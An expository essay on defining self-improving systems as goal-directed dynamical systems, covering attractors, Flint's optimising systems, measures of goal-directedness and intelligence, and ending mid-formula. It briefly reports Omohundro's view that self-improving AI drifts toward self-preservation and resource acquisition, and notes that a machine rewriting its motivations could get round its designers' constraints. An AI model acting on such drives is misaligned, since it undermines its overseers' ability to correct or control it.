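# Self-improving systems as goal-directed dynamical systems

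## The definition and the terms it uses

A self-improving system is a dynamical system that pursues goals and becomes better at reaching them over time through its own activity. Organisms, institutions and machines can all fit this definition, because it concerns how a system behaves, not what it is made of. Most writers who use the phrase have artificial intelligence in mind, but Aishwaryaprajna, Bellman and Landauer (2024), in *The Idea of Optimization for Self-Improving Systems*, apply it to biological systems, which have several goals at once and keep adjusting how they deal with others and with their surroundings.

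A chess player who begins to win after losing a hundred games has improved in this sense, because the change carries over to the next game. A draining bath also moves towards an end state, but it drains no faster the next time it is filled. The definition makes this difference precise, using terms from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

### States, rules and attractors

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule that fixes how each state leads to the next. The state is everything one needs to know about the system now to work out what happens next. For a ball in a smooth bowl, the state is its position and velocity. Position alone is not enough, because a ball moving across the bottom will behave differently from one at rest there.

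The update rule determines the system's next state from its present one. For the ball in the bowl, the rule depends on gravity, friction and the bowl's shape. Applying the rule repeatedly from a starting state produces a sequence of states called a trajectory. The ball rolls down, climbs the far side to just below its starting height, rolls back, and eventually settles. Similarly, if the rule is "halve the number", the trajectory from 8 is 8, 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on towards 0.

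The ball at rest at the bottom is an attractor, a state or set of states that the system moves towards from many starting points and then stays near. All the starting states that lead to a given attractor form its basin of attraction. A ball let go anywhere inside the rim ends at the bottom, but one thrown hard enough to clear the rim ends on the floor, so its starting state belongs to a different basin. A perturbation is an outside disturbance that pushes the system off its course. The ball rolls back after a light flick, but a hard flick can knock it out of the basin.

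An attractor can be a cycle of states as well as a single point. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. On a winter day, the room then warms and cools between those limits for as long as the fuel lasts, and this cycle is the attractor. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops, the heating comes on, and the room returns to the cycle, provided the heater is strong enough.

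In *Goal-directedness* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn explain a goal as a state of affairs that a system achieves and maintains in spite of perturbations. Pursuing a goal differs from mere stability because the system has to act. A ball falls back to the bottom of a hollow unaided, but a thermostat has to turn on the heating to keep the room from drifting to the outdoor temperature. A goal can also be a range of acceptable states, as with human body temperature, or a ranking of states.

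### A first formal version

Divide the whole state into two parts. Let m stand for the condition of the system itself (a machine's program, memory and settings, or an animal's body and brain) and e for the condition of its environment. A single update rule F carries both forward one step:

(mₜ₊₁, eₜ₊₁) = F(mₜ, eₜ)

The rule has to act on the pair because each half affects the other. The heater warms the room, and the room's warmth trips the switch.

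Ability, written A(m), is how well a system in condition m would reach its goal across a stated range of circumstances, with stated time and resources. One way to compute it is to choose a set of starting environments, run the system from each for the same number of steps, score each run by how well it meets the goal, and average the scores. A depends on m and not on the system's current environment, so it does not rise just because that environment becomes easier.

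A system is then self-improving over a period, from step 0 to step n, if

1. it has a goal;
2. A(mₙ) is greater than A(m₀), with the goal, the circumstances and the resources the same in both measurements;
3. the system's own activity causes the rise.

A self-adjusting thermostat can meet all three. Suppose the goal is to warm a room to 20 degrees and no further, but the radiator stays hot after the heating stops and adds another 2 degrees. An ordinary thermostat that cuts out at 20 overshoots to 22 every time. The self-adjusting one stores a number, its lead, and cuts out that many degrees early. After each run, it adds half of the overshoot to the lead. Starting from a lead of 0, it overshoots by 2 degrees, then 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. If A is the negative of the overshoot, A has risen from −2 to −0.25 after three adjustments.

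With small changes, the example fails one clause of the definition or another. If the owner fits a radiator that cools faster, the ordinary thermostat overshoots less, but its own condition has not changed and neither has its A, which still refers to the old range of radiators. If a technician sets the lead to 2 by hand, A rises to its maximum at once, but the technician caused the increase, not the thermostat.

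The following sections take the clauses in turn, and each is more complicated than the thermostat example suggests. On goals, *Defining optimization*, a reference page from agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed agents), states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. Ability depends on which circumstances go into the average. The third clause needs both a boundary around the system and a way to assign credit across that boundary.

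### Where the idea comes from

The definition has several sources. The oldest is the account of purpose that came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, in the 1940s. Scientists were suspicious of purpose because a goal lies in the future, and the future cannot cause events in the present. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) offered a solution in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Their essay grew out of war work, which Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the present state and a target. The system responds to a measurement of the gap taken in the present, so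 the future does not have to cause anything. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, a text from the cybernetics era, adds that such a loop carries information and that questions of energy are irrelevant.

Feedback of this kind accounts for only the first clause, since an ordinary thermostat has it and never improves. The closest precedents for growth are definitions of learning. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978) defines a learning system as anything that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. Under Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, quoted in *Learning in autonomous robots* (Hexmoor and Meeden, 1996), a system learns when it changes its internal structure so as to improve some metric of its long-term performance, by a fixed standard. This is closer to the definition above, and nearly matches it if "goal" replaces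 "metric". The replacement matters because an observer can choose any metric for a system, whereas a goal has to show in what the system brings about when something disturbs it.

A separate line of thought concerns machines that design machines. Self-improvement was already a listed topic for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, an early meeting on artificial intelligence (Hall, *Self-improving AI*, 2007). In a lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good argued that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made this a short deduction. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than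 people can. Strictly, Good's argument describes a series of successor machines. Whether a machine that builds a better, separate machine has improved *itself* depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

In a September 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to improve. According to a second talk that autumn, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, such a system has formal models of its own program, logic and hardware, learns by watching itself run, reasons about possible changes, and can alter every aspect of itself. Omohundro said that no such system existed at the time, though at least five groups were working on one.

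This standard is far stricter than the three clauses. It excludes the thermostat with a lead, which has no model of itself. Omohundro also excludes evolution, because natural selection corrects only faults in situations that actually arise. His example is a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. Natural selection would weed out this behaviour only if such bumpers were common. A self-improving system in Omohundro's sense looks for its weak points before anything exposes them. In the accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he asks whether such a system would stay predictable after many generations of change. He answers that self-improvement pushes systems towards the rational agent of economic theory, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

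The cybernetic strand continues in recent work. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards, as a special case of cybernetics. The feedback loop is the same, but in reinforcement learning the feedback changes how the system acts next time as well as what it does at the moment.

### Three other definitions

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to the definition used here. It describes a machine that gets better at goal-directed behaviour "on the job" by building models of itself and its surroundings, in circumstances its designers could only partly specify. This description contains all three clauses of the definition and adds that the machine must improve while it works, after it has left the laboratory. The machine starts from a small seed of human-written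 code, then adds components as it runs and discards those that perform badly. An operator can influence it only by giving it instructions, which it weighs against its existing knowledge. Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned by observation to take part in real-time dialogue with people.

Nivel and colleagues also add limits. The designers set the mission, computing power and knowledge are always scarce, and the machine cannot rewrite the part of its program that manages its motivations, since altering it might let the machine get round its designers' constraints. By contrast, the three-clause definition requires only a goal against which to measure the rise.

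Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write for a narrower class: agents built around a foundation model, meaning a large trained network such as a language model. They describe the agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ). Here θ is the network's numerical parameters and Σ is the scaffold, the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. Self-improvement is then a "self-induced" update operator U:

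(θₜ₊₁, Σₜ₊₁) = U(all configurations so far, the signal from the agent's own execution)

The signal may be a critique, a proposed edit, or a record of what happened on a task. The agent can bring about a change either by generating experience that a separate training procedure uses to adjust θ, or by editing its own scaffold directly.

This mainly adds a requirement that changes last. Notes that an agent keeps during one task and then discards do not count, however much they help at the time. The formula does not require the change to be a good one. Ren and colleagues speak of accumulated gains in capability, but an agent that garbled its own memory every night would satisfy the formula. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on robotics, supplies the missing test in its stricter standard. A new version x′ replaces the old version x only if J(x′)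 ≥ J(x), where J is the success rate on later tasks that played no part in forming the change. This test is looser than the growth clause in one respect, because an agent that merely stays level always passes. It is stricter in another, because it forbids any drop in J along the way, whereas the growth clause compares only the start and end of a period and so allows a system to get worse before it gets better.

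Definitions also disagree about the update rule. Ren and colleagues class early learning programs, such as Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959, as advanced learning systems rather than fully self-improving ones because their learning algorithms never changed. The thermostat with a lead would fail for the same reason. Yet the operator U in Ren and colleagues' formula has no time index, so the formula does not require the learning rule to change. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, do give theirs an index. The mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes, which they call the Improver, can differ from one version of the system to the next. This allows for recursive self-improvement, where a system also becomes better at improving.

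Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), gives the most demanding of the three definitions. A continually self-improving AI, once created, can go on improving itself without help, and can do so better than its human creators could. Yang has in mind neural networks that store knowledge in their weights and have already gone through an expensive first phase of training. Such a system must keep taking new knowledge into its weights without a catastrophic loss of earlier abilities, produce its own training material and gain more from it than from existing human material, and choose its own learning algorithm.

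Under the three clauses, whether a system is self-improving depends on its own history. Yang's definition compares the system with its makers, so the answer depends partly on their skill, and a system could stop qualifying without changing if its makers became better engineers. The thermostat with a lead would never qualify, since the technician gets to 2 in one step and the thermostat only approaches it gradually. The test does not apply to an animal, which has no makers to outdo. Yang's conditions also leave out goals. Yang does not claim that current AI has goals in a human sense, and suggests only that the drive to self-improvement might itself count as a goal in sufficiently capable systems.

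## What it means for a dynamical system to have a goal

The first clause of the definition requires a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour by what an observer can see from outside the object. They call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship qualifies because signals from the ship correct its course. A clock runs in an orderly way and was designed for a purpose, but it does not qualify because its movement has no final condition.

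Feedback does not always bring a system to its goal. A machine chasing a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing more widely each time until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Some purposeful acts also involve no correction on the way. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to guide the movement. A general account of goals therefore has to describe where a system ends up without specifying how it gets there.

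### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* uses attractors to define what it means for a system to have a goal. An optimising system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and it still tends towards that target set if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer finding the square root of 2. The program holds an estimate x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The update rule is

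x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

From x = 1, the first step gives 1.004, and later steps slowly raise it to 1.41421. If someone overwrites x with 5 partway through, the next step gives 4.54, and later steps bring the estimate back down to 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after this kind of change.

Flint treats every number the computer can store as a possible starting point, but this set is too large. From −1 the program reaches −1.41421, and from 0 it never moves. Above about 22.4 it overshoots by more at every step, like the machine chasing the light. The example still works, since every positive start up to about 15.8 leads to the right answer, and Flint says elsewhere that all basins have an edge.

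Another example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials, a blueprint and reasons to follow it. If someone comes in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. The target set contains the arrangements of matter in which the house matches the blueprint, and the basin contains all those with viable builders and usable materials. Scrambling the atoms in the chamber would take the system out of its basin, because there would be no builders left.

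Flint treats the builders and the building site as one system and does not ask which part does the optimising. That question has no answer for a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, without one part making the rest grow. If Flint is right, the goal belongs to the system's condition m and its environment e together, and only measuring ability requires separating them.

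Optimising systems also differ in how easy their targets are to change. Flipping a few bits in a robot's memory could make it carry a vase to a different room, but no change that small would make a ball roll to a different valley.

### Attractors that need upkeep

In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2023) adds that a goal must be an attractor far from equilibrium, meaning a condition that lasts only while energy flows through the system. Mammals, for example, keep their blood at about 90% water. If the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. This regulation stops when the animal dies.

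Heylighen argues that attractors explain the features by which earlier writers recognised goal-directed behaviour. Equifinality means reaching the same end from many starting points, as a system does when those points lie in the same basin of attraction. Plasticity means reaching the end by different routes, and each starting point in a basin has its own trajectory. Persistence means carrying on after a setback. If a disturbance moves the system to another state in the basin, the update rule still leads to the attractor from there. Negative feedback follows too, since a system that returns to an attractor reduces its deviation from it. Attractors also account for concerted action, in which many parts contribute to one result, because an attractor is a condition of the whole system.

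Heylighen had already worked on the restriction with Busseniers and Veloz. Their 2021 paper, *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrasts a leaf with a sailing boat. The leaf goes wherever the wind blows, but the boat can use the same wind to zigzag against it, so the wind does not determine where the boat ends up.

### Four hard cases

A ball in a valley passes Flint's test, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and does so again after a push. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier across the slope stops the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over, so the system with the robot is more robust. Researchers at Dovetail, an agent foundations group, also count the ball as an optimiser. They say in *Defining optimization* that attractors are optimisers, though agents are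 the more interesting kind.

Heylighen excludes the ball because it needs no energy to stay where it is. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls the search for a principled way to exclude such cases the equilibrium problem. His paper *Goal-directed systems and the good* reviews attempts to solve it by requiring more complexity, most of them based on the work of Ernest Nagel. Requiring a goal-directed system to depend on two independent variables still admits a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, because its length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces still admits a steel pendulum above a magnet. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water level in the blood.

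Bedau concludes that the pendulum has no goal because its return to rest is of no value to anyone. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble's behaviour would serve a goal, even though the marble would roll exactly as before. So we cannot tell from the dynamics alone whether a system has a goal.

Energy use separates goal-directed systems from others better than complexity does, but some odd systems also meet the energy criterion. A whirlpool over a plughole lasts only while water flows in, and it forms again if a hand breaks it up. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from Heylighen's research group at CLEA in Brussels, excludes some systems of this kind as too fragile. One example is the circular currents in a liquid heated from below, which a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy. The group does not yet know how large a basin of attraction has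 to be for a system to count as goal-directed.

Bedau's test has a different drawback. It excludes a chess program that plays against itself on a forgotten server, because the program benefits nobody. But the program could get steadily better at winning, so a definition of self-improvement should cover it. It is simpler to say the ball has a very weak goal. The growth clause still excludes it from the self-improving systems, because the ball doesn't get better at rolling.

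The second hard case is a capped bottle of water, which Daniel Filan proposed as a counterexample to some definitions of optimisation. The cap confines the water molecules to a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, but nobody would call the cap an optimiser. The system fails Flint's test because the target set, with all the water inside, is no smaller than the basin, since the water has to be inside to begin with. It also fails because a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint notes that these two reasons are the same, since a tendency to return would make the basin larger than the target.

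The third case is a system that supposedly aims at whatever it happens to do. Any sequence of events has an outcome, and one could always call that outcome the goal. *Defining optimization* does not regard this as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to clarify it. Flint's requirement of robustness rules out many such goals. For example, balls bouncing around a billiard table are not aiming at the exact layout in which they come to rest, because nudging one ball would make them stop in a different layout.

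A billiard table has a target set if its state includes the balls' speeds, although Flint says it has none. Friction brings every ball to rest from a huge variety of motions, and does so again after a nudge, so "all balls at rest" is a small target set with a wide basin. Whether the table counts as an optimising system therefore depends on how we describe its states and which target we test. Robustness rules out many invented goals but does not identify a single real one.

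The last case is an ergodic system, whose trajectory eventually spreads over all the available states and so never settles. Physical laws are often ergodic. A strict attractor is a region that a system can enter but not leave. By that standard, the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death, as *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) points out. The Dovetail researchers respond that optimisation can be a temporary property of a trajectory. Flint's sealed chamber also ends up full of uniform gas, but only long after the builders have finished the house. He suggests either assuming an outside power source or asking whether the system tends towards its target up to a time limit T. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* offers a graded measure of an attractor, the probability that the system enters a region minus the probability that it leaves.

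### Creatures without energy

A newer objection to Heylighen's restriction comes from Lenia, a simulated world made of a grid in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At every step, the number rises or falls according to a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, certain patterns, which researchers call creatures, hold together and glide across the grid.

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) put four of these creatures into ten environments with blind regions, which the weighted averages leave out. They ran each creature for 2,000 steps in each of 360 starting directions. Contact with a blind region can destroy a creature. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blind regions, although nobody had designed or evolved them to do so. The fourth died when it met one.

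To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a blind patch of three cells by three at every point on each creature's body. Some patches made no lasting difference and some were fatal. The patches that turned a creature sharply lay close to the fatal ones, and the creature stayed distorted for a long time before it regained its shape. The disturbance had carried it close to the edge of its basin of attraction. The creature returns to the same shape but not to the same heading, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. The goal, if there is one, is to keep the shape. Turning away from danger is a by-product, and they stress that the creatures' dynamics could equally have turned them towards it.

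Lenia has no variable that stands for energy, so Heylighen's restriction excludes these creatures however well they recover. The electricity used by the computer running Lenia cannot count, because a simulation of a ball in a bowl uses electricity too, and the restriction was supposed to exclude the ball. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place all such systems on one scale according to the geometry of their attractors and basins. They do not have such a measure yet, and their evidence comes from four creatures and one kind of disturbance. The objection to the restriction is still a good one. Energy use is a useful sign that a physical system has to work for its goal, but a definition that has to cover programs cannot require it.

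### Goals as an observer's choice

The words "may be interpreted" in Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition leave room for a different view, that an observer attributes goals to a system. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase was vague but thought that the purpose of a voluntary act was a physiological fact. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take the opposite side. Agency, for them, is a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that any measurement of it depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices that the system itself does not dictate. They start from a standard definition with four conditions and argue that each requires such a choice:

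1. An agent has a boundary. There are often several reasonable places to draw one. Niels Bohr's example was a person holding a stick, which one can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
2. An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings is, and a wall collapsing under a wrecking ball is not. In a formal causal model, however, the answer can change with the variables that the modeller includes.
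3. An agent has goals. But every system with outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat whose output is always 20 degrees can pass for one with the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". A reward function that gives zero for everything fits any behaviour at all. One needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.
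4. An agent adapts what it does to what it receives. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

An agent has to meet all four conditions, so whether a system counts as an agent depends on all these choices. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically or proved their claim.

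The third premise matters most here, and the broken thermostat is less of a problem than it looks. If someone opens a window, a working thermostat brings the room back to 20 degrees, while the broken one keeps giving the same output however cold the room gets. If the broken thermostat's goal were only to give that output, nothing that happened in the room could take it away from its goal, and the target set would be no smaller than the basin, as with the capped bottle.

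Abel and colleagues could answer that someone still has to choose the target, the disturbances and the time limit, and the billiard table shows that this is true. But a measurement can depend on such choices without being arbitrary. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but each measurement has only one right answer. Similarly, once an observer has made these choices, whether the system returns to the target is a matter of fact.

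On a stronger version of the observer view, a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that this would mean there were no goals before there were people, that undiscovered species have none now, and that caring deeply about a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl would give the marble a goal. Abel and colleagues are not committed to these conclusions, since they say only that one has to choose a frame before measuring.

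The observer could also play a role earlier, in choosing the system. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether the same physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent.

Some theorists of life try to ground goals in the system itself. According to *A Matter of Time* (2026), an autonomous organisation generates its own most basic goal, which is to remain viable, whereas a machine usually gets its goal from someone outside. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to short-lived goals, which they describe as transient attractors in an organism's interaction with its surroundings, ultimately connected to its self-maintenance. This approach works best for organisms. As Busseniers and colleagues acknowledge, systems sometimes have goals that are independent of their survival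 or even work against it. A definition that also covers machines and institutions has to allow goals that came from outside.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring goal-directedness*, quantify goal-directedness from an observer's point of view. They define a decision as goal-directed with respect to a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, to the extent that an observer can predict the decision well by supposing that it maximises that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) set out this definition and then criticise it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*.

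The standard example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. Suppose each junction offers two turnings. A model in which the mouse moves at random gives each turning a probability of 0.5. If the mouse heads for the cheese nine times out of ten, a model that gives the turning toward the cheese a probability of 0.9 predicts its choices better, by about 0.53 bits of information per junction. The advantage is 1 bit for a mouse that always heads for the cheese and 0 for one that wanders at random.

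Rajcic and Søgaard first object that if the cheese is removed from the maze, no route is better than any other, so random wandering looks the same as an ideal search. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for goal-directedness with respect to any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so every behaviour is as goal-directed as every other. That seems tolerable, since nothing the mouse does in an empty maze could reveal whether it wants cheese.

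Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger. A tennis player may want simply to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always add another condition to a goal, and past behaviour often fits both versions. Further tests, such as replacing the cheese with bread, can distinguish them, but there will always be more versions to test.

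If there is a second mouse and each mouse's choice depends on what the other is about to do, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the method that works for one agent no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

One could also look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They infer that systems do not encode their goals directly. The experiment only weakly supports this, because sorting data points is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here. Flint, for example, classes a network that identifies faces in images as an AI system but not an optimising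 system.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe the fit between a model and a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be an objective property of the system alone. They suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations with several agents.

The main problem with using a predictive measure to study self-improvement is that it does not separate having a goal from being good at reaching it. A chess beginner who blunders often will score as less goal-directed than a grandmaster, even if the beginner cares more about winning. As the beginner improves, the score rises, but it doesn't show whether the goal or the ability has changed. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), whose work Rajcic and Søgaard describe, offer a way round this for language models. They test what a model can do, work out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and then compare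 the model's actual behaviour with that.

### Target sets and utility functions

The attractor account describes a goal as a target set, while the predictive measure uses a utility function. Each can be converted into the other to some extent. A target set is equivalent to a utility function that assigns 1 to states inside the set and 0 to states outside it. To convert a utility function into a target set, one can choose a threshold and include every state whose utility exceeds it.

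The second conversion loses information. The self-adjusting thermostat overshoots by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 degrees in successive runs. If the target is to finish within half a degree of 20, the first two runs fail and the last two succeed, so only the improvement from 1 to 0.5 shows. If the goal is to make the overshoot as small as possible, all three improvements show.

Some goals have no natural threshold. Flint's example is a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit, so there is no point at which the goal is reached. On Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn describe the pursuit of a goal as continuing optimisation when the goal ranks states. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier definition of optimisation, which Flint discusses, also relies on a preference ordering. It measures how unlikely it is that an outcome at least as good would have come about by itself. Flint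 looks instead at whether the system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

Utility functions record gradual improvement better than target sets do, but trivial ones are easier to invent. The zero function, which fits every system, corresponds to a target set containing every possible state. We can exclude both by requiring that the system could really fail to achieve its goal.

### Fixing the goal before measuring ability

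The goal must be the same in both measurements of ability, and it must be stated before anyone looks at the results, or almost any change will count as progress. Suppose a fault in the self-adjusting thermostat makes its lead creep up to 10 degrees. The heating now cuts out at 10 degrees and the room settles at 12. An observer who chose the goal afterwards could call 12 degrees the target and report steady improvement. This would be consistent with the attractor account, since the room now returns to 12 after each disturbance. Bedau notes the general problem that if a goal is whatever state a system returns to, a malfunctioning system is directed at the wrong goal instead of failing at the right one.

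A system with much room for improvement may rarely reach its goal at first. A chess beginner loses most games, so winning is not an attractor of the beginner's play. If an outcome counted as a goal only when the system reached it reliably, winning would not be the beginner's goal, and we could not measure the beginner's improvement against it.

A system can have a goal and fail to reach it, so it helps to look at how the system responds to disturbances. A beginner at chess who loses a knight looks for a way to win back the material, and a thermostat that overshoots by 2 degrees still turns the heating on when the room is cold. A workable test is whether the response makes the system more likely to reach the target than if it had carried on as before. The beginner passes this test, but a broken thermostat fails because it doesn't respond to the temperature.

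People can measure a system's ability to reach a goal without settling whether goals are real or only attributed by an observer. If they disagree about the system's goal, they may disagree about whether it has improved, but they can still compare results once they agree on a target or scale, a set of disturbances and a period. A system that has changed its own goal in the meantime is still scored on the original one.

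## How to measure a system's ability to reach its goals

A system's ability to reach its goals depends on what it would do in many circumstances, including some that never arise, so a single result is weak evidence of it. A strong chess player who lets a child win is still a strong player. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which the less able player does better. Someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less able player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, but would do worse in almost any other game.

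The function A(m) accounts for this kind of luck by averaging scores over a range of circumstances. Its value therefore depends on which circumstances we include and how we score each run.

### Adaptive to what?

Control engineers faced the same problem when they tried to define adaptive machines. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), Drenick and Shahbender proposed in 1957 that an adaptive control system monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. This definition describes a mechanism but not how well it works.

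Zadeh (1963), in *On the definition of adaptivity*, defined adaptivity by performance instead. A system is adaptive, relative to a range of inputs and a standard of acceptable performance, if it meets the standard across the range. Abel and colleagues quote Zadeh's remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it is adaptive to. For example, the self-adjusting thermostat overshoots by 1 degree after its first adjustment. It is adaptive if an overshoot of 1 degree is acceptable, but not if the limit is half a degree.

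The range of conditions a system can handle matters as much as the standard of performance it meets. The encyclopaedia article *Adaptive Control Theory* compares a person following a signal by hand with a servo, a simple device that does the same job by correcting its error. Both cope with ordinary changes in the signal. If someone reverses the sign of the input, the servo's corrections make the error larger and it starts to oscillate, while the person notices and reverses their own response in less than half a second. So only the person is adaptive over a range that includes reversals.

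### Speed and robustness

If we treat goals as attractors, we can measure a system's ability by putting it in an environment with a set of target states, then recording how quickly the system and environment together reach that set and how large a disturbance they can recover from. A system that can reach many different targets, and return to them after disturbances, is more general than one that can do so for only a few.

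Speed and robustness can conflict, as in Flint's square-root program. Raising its step size from 0.001 to 0.01 lets it close about 16% of the remaining gap at each step near the answer, instead of 1.6%. But if someone overwrites the estimate with 10, the original program moves to 6.08 and then converges on the right answer, while the faster one moves to −29.2 and gets further away with every step. Which program is more able depends on how likely such disturbances are and how much delays matter.

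Comparing systems across targets also requires a fixed way of specifying each target. A robot that can carry a vase to any point in a house needs the coordinates of that point. If one robot gets only the coordinates and another gets a full list of movements, the second robot's success depends largely on whoever wrote the list.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that covers every kind of environment. In their framework, an agent sends actions to an environment, which returns observations and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its universal intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is

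Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- μ is one of these environments.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over the whole future.
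- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has no short description.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit one about one millionth.

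The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct. Legg and Hutter therefore want a measure that rewards agents for expecting simple patterns.

Under these weights, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. Chess is a complex environment, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails at everything else. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. This is reasonable for a measure of general intelligence, but the growth clause concerns a system's own goal. A chess program that improved from beginner to champion through practice would hardly raise its Υ.

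The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The complexity K also depends on the choice of reference computer. Changing the computer shifts K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable choices. But a shift of ten bits would change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

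Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Any real test has to approximate Υ with a finite sample of environments.

### Efficiency at acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is the wrong thing to measure if one wants to know how intelligent a system is. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into new skills:

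I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD ÷ (P + E)]

The sum runs over the possible courses of training, C, that bring the system up to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of each. The other terms are

- θ, the level of skill that counts as solving the task;
- ω, the value that the person doing the measuring places on reaching that level;
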